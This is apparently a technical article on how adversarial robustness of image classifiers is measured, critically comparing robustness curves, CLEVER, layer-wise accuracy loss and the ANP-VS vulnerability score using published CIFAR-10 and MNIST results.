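
The two definitions differ on images that the network already misclassifies. DeepFool measures the distance to any change of prediction, even if the original prediction was wrong, while the Fast Minimum-Norm definition gives these images a perturbation of zero. Suppose every correctly classified image needs a perturbation of 1.0 in both networks from the earlier example. The average is then 0.9 for the dense network and 0.6 for the compressed one if the zeros are included, but 1.0 for both if they are left out. A published average is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say which images it covers.

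### Robustness curves

Adversarial accuracy at a given budget is the share of images whose smallest successful perturbation exceeds that budget. Suppose the smallest l-infinity perturbations for ten images, in colour levels out of 255, are 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12 and 15. Clean accuracy is 90%, because the network misclassifies one image without any perturbation. At a budget of 4/255, six images are still classified correctly, and at 8/255, four are. One run of a minimum-norm attack gives all these figures, while PGD needs a new run for each budget.

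Plotting errors against the budget gives a robustness curve. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, define it as

$$R(\epsilon) = P\big(\text{some } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\| \le \epsilon \text{ has } f(x') \ne y\big)$$

The robustness curve starts at the clean error rate and can only rise. Many researchers instead plot adversarial accuracy, which is one minus this error. Göpfert and colleagues also define a margin curve, which counts every changed prediction and therefore starts at zero. For the network that always gives the same answer, the margin curve stays at zero for every budget, so only the robustness curve, which stays at 90% error, shows how poorly the network classifies.

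The accuracy curves of two networks can cross, which a single test at the original budget can't show. In the earlier example, suppose accuracy falls in a straight line as the budget grows. Each time the budget grows by its original amount, the dense network loses 45 percentage points and the compressed one loses 20, so the compressed network overtakes the dense one at 1.2 times the original budget, where both get 36% right.

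Accuracy curves also cross in practice. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared small CIFAR-10 networks from four kinds of robust training. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, the adversarially trained network was the best, with 62% adversarial accuracy against 57% for one trained with a different robust loss. At 4/255, the adversarially trained network had 32% and the other had 43%. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network was the worst of the four at 8%, and the other was the best at 27%. All three budgets are within the range researchers normally use for CIFAR-10.

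Risse and colleagues also prove that for any two separate sets of budgets, one can construct data and two classifiers so that the first classifier is more robust at every budget in one set and less robust at every budget in the other. Testing at a few selected budgets therefore doesn't solve the problem in general. Still, of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences, 12 reported results for only one budget. Similarly, of the 26 pruning methods that Piras and colleagues surveyed, only HYDRA was introduced with tests at several budgets.

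The average smallest perturbation is the area under the curve of adversarial accuracy against perturbation budget (6.3 levels for the ten images above). If two networks' curves cross, the networks can have the same average but different adversarial accuracy at the budget a user cares about.

### Estimates based on Lipschitz constants

An attack can find a perturbation that changes the prediction, but it can't prove that no smaller one would. That proof requires a limit on how fast the network's output can change, such as a Lipschitz constant. If a function has Lipschitz constant *K*, moving the input by a distance *d* changes the output by at most *K* × *d*. Suppose the score gap between the predicted class and its nearest rival is 2, and the gap can change by at most 4 per unit of distance. Then no perturbation shorter than 0.5 can change the prediction.

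Computing the exact constant is intractable even for simple networks. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, therefore estimate it near each image, in a score called CLEVER:

$$\text{CLEVER}(x) = \min\left\{\min_{j \ne c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{\hat{K}_j},\ R\right\}$$

Here *c* is the predicted class, $\hat{K}_j$ is the estimated constant for the gap between *c* and class *j*, and *R* is the radius of the region around the image. To estimate the constant, the method draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points from that region, computes the gradient's size at each point, and keeps the largest value in each batch. It then fits an extreme value distribution to the 500 maxima and uses the distribution's upper end as the estimate. The score is a distance in the same unit as the perturbation budget.

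A comparison with real attacks gives mixed support for the CLEVER score. Among four MNIST networks, the plain convolutional one had the lowest average l2 CLEVER score, 0.721. But the Carlini-Wagner attack, a strong search for small perturbations, needed an average perturbation of 1.500 to fool it, the second-largest of the four. The score should never exceed the size of a perturbation that fools the network. On ImageNet, it did so for up to 25% of images with Inception-v3, depending on the attack's target class, though usually by a small amount. With ResNet-50 and MobileNet, it did so for at most 4% of images.

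In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) points out that CLEVER only estimates a bound and doesn't guarantee one. His counterexample adds a rounding step in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network. The output then changes in jumps, and the gradient is zero almost everywhere between them. Random sampling finds only zeros, so the estimated constant is zero and the score goes to its maximum, *R*, even though the network is about as easy to fool as before. Rounding activations inside a quantized network can have the same effect, but rounding only the weights doesn't make the output change in jumps.

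Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) responded with a partial fix in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation when they compute gradients. This works if the evaluator knows which step is causing the problem. Goodfellow also worried that numerical errors can flatten gradients without warning.

Another approach derives a limit for the whole network from its weights, without sampling. For two-class classifiers, Barsbey and colleagues prove that the adversarial loss exceeds the clean loss by at most the product of the budget, an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of the layers before the last, and the size of the last layer's weights. Such limits are usually far too high to certify anything, but they may still rank networks correctly. Across a set of small networks with two hidden layers, this limit had a correlation of 0.947 with the measured gap between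 the two losses.

### Accuracy lost layer by layer

Like the vulnerability score, a method from Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, examines the inside of the network, but it measures lost accuracy instead of movement. For each layer, they train a generator that turns the layer's features back into a natural-looking image. They attack the network, generate an image from the disturbed features of layer *i*, and feed it back into the classifier. If $\text{Acc}_i$ is the share of these images that the classifier gets right, the layer's vulnerability is

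$$\text{Vul}_1 = 1 - \text{Acc}_1, \qquad \text{Vul}_i = \text{Acc}_{i-1} - \text{Acc}_i \ \text{ for } i > 1$$

In a seven-layer MNIST network with ordinary training, accuracy was 52.6% on images from the first layer and 3.5% on images from the last. The first layer therefore accounted for 47.4 points of the loss in accuracy. In an adversarially trained network, it accounted for only 4.9 points.

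The values for all the layers add up to the total error at the last layer, so each value is one layer's share of that error. Feature distortions have no such relation to errors. But the accuracy method depends on how well the generators work. The last layer of the ordinary network had a vulnerability of −0.5 points, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to imperfect generated images. The formula also includes in the first layer's value any mistakes the classifier would have made without an attack.

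Two of the four layers that the method identified as most vulnerable contained max pooling, which shrinks a grid of features by keeping only the largest value in each small block. When Zheng and colleagues replaced it with averaging and repeated the adversarial training, accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack rose from 82.0% to 87.5% on MNIST and from 45.7% to 47.1% for VGG16 on CIFAR-10.

### Budgets, attacks and architectures

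| Measure | Unit | Needs a chosen budget? | Needs the attack to find the worst case? | Comparable across architectures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | Percentage points | Yes | Yes | Yes, with clean accuracy |
| Success rate, accuracy ratio | Share of correct images | Yes | Yes | Yes, with clean accuracy |
| Loss gap | Loss | Yes | Yes | Only if confidence is similar |
| Smallest perturbation | Distance, or fraction of image length | No | Yes | Yes, on the same images and norm |
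| Robustness curve | Error rate at each budget | No, covers a range | Yes | Yes, on the same images and norm |
| CLEVER | Distance | No, but needs a radius | No, but must estimate the steepest gradient | Yes, if gradients are reliable |
| Layer-by-layer accuracy drop | Percentage points | Yes | Yes | Only roughly, since layers differ |
| Vulnerability score | Feature units | Yes | Not defined as a worst case | No, unless feature scales match |

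If an attack misses the worst case, every measure based on accuracy, loss or smallest perturbation overstates the network's robustness. CLEVER usually overstates it too if its samples miss the steepest gradients. Agreement between several measures is therefore weak evidence when they all rely on the same gradients.

Measures defined by the input and the prediction work best for comparing architectures, since a pixel and a wrong answer mean the same thing in every network. CLEVER also suits these comparisons, although it uses class scores, because it divides the gap between scores by a Lipschitz constant. Multiplying all the scores by 10 multiplies both the gap and the constant by 10, so the quotient stays the same. The vulnerability score has no such division to cancel the scale of the features, so it changes with that scale even when the predictions stay the same.

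## What do the scores show when read beside clean and adversarial accuracy?

In experiments that Madaan, Shin and Hwang published in 2020, pruning an ordinary CIFAR-10 network halved its vulnerability score, but the pruned network still misclassified about 86% of the attacked test images. Some networks in these experiments were easy to attack despite having good scores, and others were hard to attack despite bad ones. In other cases, the score and adversarial accuracy improved together.

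The researchers compared eight kinds of network on each of three datasets. They used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, for MNIST and VGG16 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. All the figures are averages over five runs under the same 40-step PGD attack, with an l-infinity budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the two CIFAR datasets.

Two of the eight networks had no defence. One had ordinary training, and the other was a version of it made by Bayesian pruning, which learns the same kind of on/off switches as ANP-VS but uses only clean images. The other six all used some form of adversarial training:

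- plain adversarial training;
- a Bayesian version, which learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value;
- adversarial training that starts from a pretrained network;
- ADMM, which combines adversarial training with pruning;
- TRADES, which adds a penalty when the network's outputs for the clean and the attacked image differ;
- ANP-VS.

The table gives the white-box vulnerability score of each network, followed by its adversarial accuracy under the same attack.

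| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.129; 0.00% | 0.077; 13.79% | 0.143; 2.81% |
| Bayesian pruning | 0.091; 0.00% | 0.037; 14.30% | 0.067; 3.12% |
| Adversarial training | 0.045; 88.03% | 0.050; 49.85% | 0.079; 19.07% |
| Bayesian adversarial training | 0.364; 88.44% | 0.267; 51.87% | 0.446; 19.40% |
| Pretrained, then adversarial training | 0.412; 88.26% | 0.041; 52.25% | 0.071; 19.86% |
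| ADMM | 0.041; 88.47% | 0.034; 47.37% | 0.060; 19.65% |
| TRADES | 0.037; 89.67% | 0.045; 52.08% | 0.065; 21.21% |
| ANP-VS | 0.017; 91.31% | 0.019; 56.21% | 0.035; 22.35% |

Clean accuracy does not show how vulnerable a network is to adversarial examples. On MNIST, all eight networks classify between 99.0% and 99.4% of the clean digits correctly, but their adversarial accuracy ranges from 0% to 91%. On CIFAR-10, the two undefended networks have the highest clean accuracy and by far the lowest adversarial accuracy.

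### Pruning that lowers the score and leaves the errors

Bayesian pruning removed about three quarters of the units in the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but clean accuracy rose slightly, from 92.76% to 92.91%. The vulnerability score fell from 0.077 to 0.037. On their own, these two results would suggest that pruning made the network much less vulnerable without reducing its clean accuracy.

Adversarial accuracy rose from 13.79% to 14.30%, which is 51 more images out of the 10,000 in the test set. The attack made 85.1% of the network's correct predictions wrong before pruning and 84.6% after. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100, where the score fell by more than half, clean accuracy rose by about two points, and adversarial accuracy rose by 0.31 points.

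On MNIST the score fell by 29%, from 0.129 to 0.091, while adversarial accuracy was 0.00% both before and after pruning. This is weaker evidence against the score than it seems, because a budget of 0.3 breaks every image in both networks, and an accuracy of zero can't show a small improvement. The pruned network may need larger perturbations than the original, and if so, a test at a budget of 0.05 or 0.1 could have separated them. The CIFAR-10 result has less of this problem, since an accuracy of 14% can rise or fall.

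The black-box results support the score slightly more. When the adversarial images came from another ordinarily trained network, pruning raised accuracy on MNIST from 8.02% to 12.99%, while the black-box score fell from 0.113 to 0.078. On CIFAR-10, the black-box score halved, from 0.065 to 0.033, but accuracy rose only from 41.65% to 42.88%. The score reflected a change in how the pruned networks responded to attack, but the change in errors was far too small to justify describing the network as half as vulnerable.

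### Networks in the wrong order

Besides exaggerating improvements, the score can rank networks in the wrong order. The pruned CIFAR-10 network has a better score than the adversarially trained one (0.037 against 0.050), but its adversarial accuracy is 14.30%, against 49.85%. It gets over 3,500 more of the 10,000 attacked images wrong.

The score and adversarial accuracy disagree for other pairs too. On CIFAR-10, the pruned network ranks third of the eight by score but seventh by adversarial accuracy. Its score is better than those of TRADES and both the plain and pretrained versions of adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, it has a better score than plain adversarial training (0.067 against 0.079) but about a sixth of the adversarial accuracy. The score puts these two networks in the right order only on MNIST.

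The scores on MNIST are wrong in the opposite direction. The network that was pretrained before adversarial training classifies 88.26% of the attacked digits correctly, yet its score of 0.412 is more than three times as high as that of the ordinary network, which the attack fools on every image. Adversarial training without pretraining gives almost the same adversarial accuracy, 88.03%, but a score of 0.045, about a ninth of the pretrained network's.

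The figure of 0.412 might be a misplaced decimal point, especially as the pretrained CIFAR-10 network scores 0.041, but the same MNIST network's black-box score is also very high, at 0.381, so the error would have had to happen twice. The Bayesian adversarially trained networks have the same problem on all three datasets. Their scores are five to eight times those of plain adversarial training, although their adversarial accuracy is slightly better each time. Some of that movement may not come from the attack, because a Bayesian network can draw new weights each time it runs.

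No single cutoff score separates the robust networks from the others. On MNIST, the two networks with no robustness score 0.091 and 0.129. Four networks with an adversarial accuracy of 88% or more score below both, and two score far above both.

### Where the score and the accuracy improve together

The strongest evidence for the score comes from an ablation, in which Madaan and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately. Adding only the vulnerability suppression loss, without pruning, to plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowered the score from 0.050 to 0.024 and raised adversarial accuracy from 49.85% to 51.52%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 87.5%.

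This is a fairer test than the comparison between pruning and adversarial training. The two networks have the same architecture, number of units and clean accuracy, so the difference can't come from removing units or losing clean accuracy. The score halved when only the suppression loss changed, even though that loss has such a tiny weight on CIFAR-10 that it seemed doubtful it could affect training at all. Unless the ablation used a larger weight, the code probably penalizes something bigger than the averaged score.

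The full method, ANP-VS, did better still, with a score of 0.019, an adversarial accuracy of 56.21% and a clean accuracy of 88.18%. Its network is smaller than the adversarially trained one and outperforms it on all three measures.

However, the changes in the score and in adversarial accuracy don't match in size. Adding the suppression loss lowered the score by 0.026 and raised adversarial accuracy by 1.67 points. Moving from there to ANP-VS lowered the score by another 0.005 and raised adversarial accuracy by 4.69 points. The second step gained almost three times as much accuracy with about a fifth of the drop in score. If the score measured vulnerability on a roughly regular scale, the first step should have produced the larger gain.

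Three comparisons on CIFAR-10 happen to involve a fall of about half, which makes the mismatch easy to see:

| Comparison | Score | Gain in adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training to Bayesian pruning | 0.077 to 0.037 | 0.51 points |
| Adversarial training to adversarial training with the suppression loss | 0.050 to 0.024 | 1.67 points |
| Bayesian pruning to ANP-VS | 0.037 to 0.019 | 41.91 points |

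The last comparison is between two pruned networks that have lost almost the same share of their units, about 76% and 77%. Counting removed units as zeros would therefore lower both scores by a similar factor, so it can't explain why only one network resists the attack. Unlike the other network, ANP-VS was trained on adversarial images. Adding that training lowers the vulnerability score, but pruning an undefended network lowers it just as much, with almost no gain in robustness.

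So the score can halve whether adversarial accuracy rises by half a point or by 42 points. Even when both improve, one can't work out from the score how much adversarial accuracy has risen.

### Rank correlations across the eight networks

Individual pairs can be unrepresentative, so it is worth checking how well the two orderings agree overall. Spearman's rank correlation does this without assuming that the score has a regular scale. Rank the eight networks from lowest to highest score, then from lowest to highest adversarial accuracy, and let *d* be the difference between a network's two ranks. With no ties, the correlation is

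$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of networks. A value of −1 means that a lower score always goes with a higher adversarial accuracy, as it should. A value of 0 means that the two orderings are unrelated.

On CIFAR-10, ANP-VS has the lowest score and the highest accuracy, so its ranks are 1 and 8 and it contributes 49 to the sum. The ordinary network has ranks 7 and 1 and contributes 36. The pruned network, with ranks 3 and 2, contributes only 1, because its low score goes with a low accuracy. The eight contributions add up to 110, which gives

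$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 110}{8 \times 63} = -0.31$$

The same calculation, adjusted for the tie at 0.00% on MNIST, gives the first row below.

| Networks included | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | −0.63 | −0.31 | −0.67 |
| All except ANP-VS | −0.45 | 0.04 | −0.50 |
| Only the six with adversarial training | −0.83 | −0.37 | −0.77 |

All three correlations in the first row have the right sign, but they are weak for a measure that is supposed to track vulnerability. With only eight networks, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.74 to be significant at the conventional 5% level, and none of them is. There may still be a relation, since eight networks are too few to establish any but a very strong one.

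ANP-VS, the only network trained to lower its vulnerability score, also strongly influences the result. It ranks first on both measures in every dataset, which pulls each correlation towards −1. Without it, the correlation on CIFAR-10 disappears, and ranking the other seven networks by vulnerability score works no better than ranking them at random.

The score does better on MNIST and CIFAR-100 without the two undefended networks. It then ranks only networks that have had some adversarial training, which is closer to how a researcher would use it to compare defences. But adversarial accuracy within this group differs by only about three points from worst to best on both datasets, and some of the rankings depend on a few tenths of a point. On MNIST, for example, ADMM is ahead of Bayesian adversarial training by 0.03 points. These correlations also leave out the distinction that matters most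 to a user, between a network with a working defence and one without.

### Feature changes within a single network

Comparing different networks is a hard test of the score because their features can have different scales. We can avoid this problem by checking, within one network, whether the attack causes more errors on the images whose features it disturbs most.

*Latent Feature Relation Consistency for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports a test of this kind on CIFAR-10, with a related measure. It takes a batch of *B* images and computes how similar the latent features of each pair of images are, which gives a matrix *M*. It then does the same for the attacked versions of those images and averages the changes:

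$$DS = \frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\big|M_{ij}(X') - M_{ij}(X)\big|$$

where *X* is the clean batch and *X′* the attacked one. For each batch, the paper compares this number with how many more images the network gets wrong under attack.

The Pearson correlation between feature disturbance and lost accuracy across batches was 0.491 for a network with plain adversarial training, 0.366 for one trained with TRADES, and 0.428 for one trained to give similar class scores to clean and attacked images. A positive correlation is expected because the paper compares a disturbance with a loss of accuracy. The paper calls these correlations moderately strong, but squaring them shows that differences in feature disturbance account for only 13% to 24% of the batch-to-batch variation in lost accuracy.

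Some of the remaining variation is probably noise, because the number of extra errors in a batch depends partly on which images it contains, and this weakens any correlation. The measure also differs from the vulnerability score because it compares images with each other rather than measuring how far each one has moved. An attack that rotated all the features together would leave the similarities unchanged but could produce a high vulnerability score. With those reservations, the result fits the CIFAR-10 ablation. Among otherwise similar networks or images, less disturbance inside the network is loosely associated with fewer errors.

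### Two scores for the same method

The paper reports two different sets of scores for ANP-VS, so the scores are less certain than their three decimal places imply. In the main comparison, ANP-VS scores 0.019 on CIFAR-10 and 0.017 on MNIST. In the ablation, it scores 0.016 and 0.011, which makes the MNIST score about a third lower. The two sets may come from separate runs or slightly different ways of computing the average, but the paper does not explain the difference.

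ANP-VS has the lowest score whichever of its two published figures is right, but the discrepancy matters when comparing networks with closer scores. On CIFAR-10, ADMM scores 0.034 and Bayesian pruning scores 0.037. That difference is no larger than the gap between the two published figures for ANP-VS on the same dataset, so it doesn't show that either network is less vulnerable than the other.

The discrepancy also affects the estimate of what pruning adds to the suppression loss. Going from adversarial training with the suppression loss to the full method lowers the score by 0.005 if we use the main table's 0.019 for the full method, and by 0.008 if we use the ablation's 0.016. The accuracy gain per unit of fall in the score is about fifteen times that of the previous step with the main table's figure, and about nine times with the ablation's. Accuracy gains are therefore out of proportion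 to falls in the score with either figure, but the size of the mismatch is uncertain.

In an appendix table, one of the black-box accuracies for Bayesian pruning is identical to the sparsity figure for the same network, which looks like a copying error. The Bayesian pruning figures used here all come from the main comparison.

### No re-test with stronger attacks

All the adversarial accuracies in the 2020 paper come from PGD, and a stronger attack could lower them. There seems to be no published re-test of ANP-VS that shows by how much. Later work on pruning mentions the method without running it. *Masking Adversarial Damage* (Lee, Kim and Ro, 2022) describes its suppression of feature distortions, but compares its own pruning method with ADMM, HYDRA and the removal of the smallest weights. *Neural architecture search for adversarial robustness via learnable pruning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues,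 2024) calls ANP-VS the most relevant earlier method and says that it performs poorly at high pruning ratios. The only pruning methods it compares with its own are ADMM and HYDRA.

Their results give some idea of what a re-test might find. Li and colleagues attacked VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, first with 50-step PGD and ten restarts, then with the stronger AutoAttack. For the networks pruned to 50% or 90% sparsity, accuracy was 2.2 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. A similar drop would bring ANP-VS down from 56% to between 50% and 54%. The drop could be larger, because Madaan and colleagues' 40-step attack was probably weaker than Li and colleagues' PGD attack.

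A loss of that size could change the ranking, because networks don't all lose the same amount. Li and colleagues also tested two unpruned networks, one trained with TRADES and the other with MART, a form of adversarial training that puts more emphasis on misclassified images. The MART network led by 6.1 points under PGD but by only 3.1 under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, ANP-VS leads plain adversarial training by 6.4 points and the pretrained version by only 4.0. Some of these leads could easily disappear under AutoAttack too, so the evidence that a lower score goes with better robustness is the less secure part of the 2020 results.

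The evidence against the score is more secure. A stronger attack can't raise the pruned CIFAR-10 network's adversarial accuracy of 14.30%, so the order of the two networks would reverse only if the attack lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by more than 35 points. In Li and colleagues' experiments, no VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 lost more than about 8.5 points. A re-test would also need new vulnerability scores, because the features would be responding to different images.

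## Why can vulnerability fall while clean accuracy stays the same?

Clean accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest score on each unmodified test image. Two networks can give the same answers on the test set even if one reacts more strongly to small changes in the images or uses larger numbers internally.

A vulnerability score can fall for three reasons while clean accuracy stays the same. Compression may have made the network less sensitive to small changes in the image, which is a real improvement. The other two reasons are artefacts of measurement. The evaluator may have counted removed units as zeros, or the network's features may have shrunk without any effect on its output. In both cases the network is just as easy to attack as before.

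Vulnerability can also rise while clean accuracy stays almost the same. *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) quantized the activations of a Wide ResNet, a residual network with many channels per layer, to 5 bits. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changed, from 94.8% to 94.7%, but its accuracy under attack by the fast gradient sign method at 8/255 fell from 39.3% to 30.2%.

### Lower sensitivity near the data

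A classifier with two input features is enough to show the real improvement. Suppose the correct class *y* is +1 or −1, and the input is always *y*(1, 0.1), which is either (1, 0.1) or (−1, −0.1). The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and predicts the sign of the sum. Its margin, the sum multiplied by *y*, is positive when the prediction is correct.

Suppose a linear classifier has weights of 1 and 10, and every example has inputs of 1 and 0.1, with signs that match its class (+1 or −1). The margin is 1 × 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.2 can shift each input by 0.2 against the correct class, which lowers the margin by 0.2 × (1 + 10) = 2.2 and changes the prediction. If pruning removes the second weight, the margin falls to 1, but the attacker can now lower it by only 0.2. Pruning therefore cuts the attack success rate from 100%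 to 0%, while clean accuracy stays at 100%.

| Weights | Margin | Largest shift at budget 0.2 | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Budget needed to reach the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 2 | 2.2 | 100% | 0% | 0.18 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 0 and 10 | 1 | 2 | 100% | 0% | 0.1 |

Magnitude pruning would produce the classifier in the last row, because it removes the smaller weight. The attack shifts this classifier's output slightly less than the original's (2 against 2.2), but the classifier is easier to attack because pruning has halved the margin. For pruning to reduce vulnerability, the shift has to fall by more than the margin does.

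Theoretical guarantees based on sensitivity alone call for caution. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) uses a limit on how fast a network's output can change to prove that pruning can only improve the certified robustness of networks trained by reinforcement learning. Its experiments with simulated robots had more mixed results. In the hopper task, robustness rose until pruning had removed about 40% of the weights, after which worsening performance on the task itself became the dominant effect. In the walker2d task, robustness rose at first but collapsed when pruning went past 50%.

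Pruning a classifier may not lower its sensitivity, because retraining can enlarge the remaining weights. Barsbey and colleagues argue that compression harms robustness to the extent that it raises the layers' operator norms, which limit how much each layer can amplify a change in its input.

Lin and colleagues showed that an unquantized network can become less sensitive without losing clean accuracy. They added a training penalty that discourages each layer from amplifying changes in its input. With the strongest penalty, the unquantized Wide ResNet reached 95.9% clean and 49.1% adversarial accuracy, up from 94.8% and 39.3%. The 5-bit version reached 51.8% adversarial accuracy. The adversarial figures come from a single-step attack, and a stronger one would probably lower them a lot.

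### Robust and non-robust features

In the two-input classifier, the second input is as good as the first at identifying the class, but a much smaller perturbation can reverse it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give this distinction a formal definition. For them, a feature is any function *f* that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They compare two quantities:

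$$\text{usefulness} = \mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big], \qquad \text{robust usefulness} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

A feature is useful if it correlates positively with the correct label, and robust if that correlation stays positive under the worst allowed perturbation of the input. A useful feature is non-robust if an allowed perturbation can remove or reverse the correlation.

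After rescaling, both inputs in the example have a usefulness of 1. At a budget of 0.2, the robust usefulness of the first is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. For the second it is (0.1 − 0.2)/0.1 = −1, so the attacker can make that input indicate the wrong class every time. Ordinary training does not discourage use of the second input, because using both doubles the margin on clean data and so lowers the loss.

In the example, removing a non-robust feature doesn't reduce clean accuracy because either input is enough on its own, but that isn't always so. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes data in which one feature equals the correct class, *y*, with probability 0.95, while *d* others are each weakly related to it. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean *ηy* and variance 1, where *η* is small.

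With 900 weak features and *η* = 0.1, each feature is almost useless alone, but the sign of their average gives the correct class 99.9% of the time because the average has a standard deviation of only 1/30. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.1*y* to −0.1*y*, which reduces the accuracy of a classifier that uses their average to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

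Tsipras and colleagues prove that, on these data, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% adversarial accuracy once the perturbation budget is at least 2*η*, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. Pruning away the weak features would make such a network far more robust but lower its clean accuracy by almost five points. If clean accuracy doesn't fall after compression, either the network had other features to rely on or compression didn't remove the non-robust ones.

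Real images seem to lie between these two examples. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST without adversarial training, using only features relatively well correlated with the label, and the classifiers were robust. As they added features less correlated with the label, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. Selecting features this way is close to what a pruning method would do if it removed weights according to the robustness of the features they carry.

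Non-robust features carry a lot of information in photographs. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled the image with that class, so the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data. A compressed network that stopped using non-robust features would need to replace them with other informative features to keep its clean accuracy.

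Non-robust features also don't account for every adversarial example. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) identify another kind, adversarial bugs, which exploit weaknesses in one particular set of weights instead of patterns in the data. To tell the two kinds apart, they check whether the perturbation also changes the predictions of other networks with the same architecture and training but different random starting weights.

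Random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes usually disrupt bugs. After these changes, ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's chosen class 95% of the time. Examples designed not to affect other networks kept it only 4% of the time, and 86% went back to the original class. Crawford and colleagues found that bugs made up a sizeable share of successful attacks at small budgets, while attacks at larger budgets mostly used non-robust features.

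Compression changes the weights, so it could presumably remove some blind spots and create others while the network keeps using the same features of the data. Clean accuracy would then stay about the same, and adversarial accuracy might change at small perturbation budgets but hardly at all at large ones. This is a guess, because Crawford and colleagues did not test compressed networks.

### Removed units counted as zeros

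The score can also fall because of how the evaluator averages distortion across units. Suppose a layer has ten units, each with a distortion of 0.1, but the next layer gives five of them a weight of zero. Deleting those five changes no prediction on clean or adversarial images. But if the evaluator still divides by ten and counts the deleted units as zeros, the layer's average falls from 0.1 to 0.05.

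Dividing by the five remaining units gives 0.1 again, but only because all ten units moved equally. If the five useless units had moved by 0.3 each, the original average would have been 0.2. Deleting them would bring the average over the remaining units to 0.1, so the score would still halve without any change in the network's behaviour. If the useless units had moved less than the others, deleting them would have raised the score.

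A fairer comparison uses the same units both times. The evaluator averages the distortion of the units that survive compression, first in the dense network and then in the compressed one. In both versions of the example, the average is 0.1 before and after compression.

Whether the vulnerability score's average includes removed units can reverse the interpretation of a published result. When Bayesian pruning removed about 76% of the units in Madaan and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the score fell from 0.077 to 0.037. If the average counts removed units as zeros, and every layer lost the same share, the surviving units moved by about 0.037/0.24 = 0.154 on average, twice as much as the dense network's units. If the average leaves removed units out, the surviving units moved about half as much as the dense network's.

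Unstructured pruning can cause the same problem less visibly. It removes individual weights, but a unit that loses all its incoming weights gives the same output for every image. Its distortion is then zero, but it still counts towards the size of the layer.

### Rescaling a layer

The vulnerability score also depends on the size of a network's features, which can change without any effect on its output. The reason is a property of the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For any positive number *c*,

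$$\text{ReLU}(c\,z) = c \cdot \text{ReLU}(z)$$

Consider a hidden layer *h* followed by an output layer *o*:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad o = W_2 h + b_2$$

Now multiply $W_1$ and $b_1$ by *c*, and divide $W_2$ by *c*. The new hidden layer is

$$h' = \text{ReLU}(c\,W_1 x + c\,b_1) = c\,h$$

and the new output is

$$o' = \frac{W_2}{c}\,(c\,h) + b_2 = o$$

The output is the same for every possible image. But the distortion of each hidden feature is now

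$$|h'_k - \tilde{h}'_k| = c\,|h_k - \tilde{h}_k|$$

Suppose a unit outputs 2 on the clean image and 2.4 on the adversarial one, and the next layer multiplies its output by 3, so the unit contributes 6 and 7.2. With *c* = 0.1, the unit outputs 0.2 and 0.24 and the outgoing weight becomes 30. The contributions are still 6 and 7.2, but the unit's distortion has fallen from 0.4 to 0.04.

Two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients with respect to the image, so PGD started from the same random points produces the same adversarial images for both, apart from rounding errors. The networks therefore have the same clean accuracy, and the same adversarial accuracy at every perturbation budget.

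We can rescale every hidden layer at once. If we multiply the features of layer *l* by $c_l$ and divide the next layer's weights by $c_l$ to compensate, the score becomes the average of $c_l \bar{v}_l$ over the layers. The small network from earlier, with layer averages of 0.175 and 0.2, has a score of 0.1875. A factor of 0.1 in both layers lowers it to 0.01875, and we can give the network any positive score by choosing the factors.

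In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this symmetry to show that rescaling a network's weights can make several measures of the loss's sensitivity to small weight changes arbitrarily large without changing the function the network computes. This challenged some researchers' belief that networks with low sensitivity of this kind do better on new data. The vulnerability score has the same weakness, although it measures sensitivity to changes in the image.

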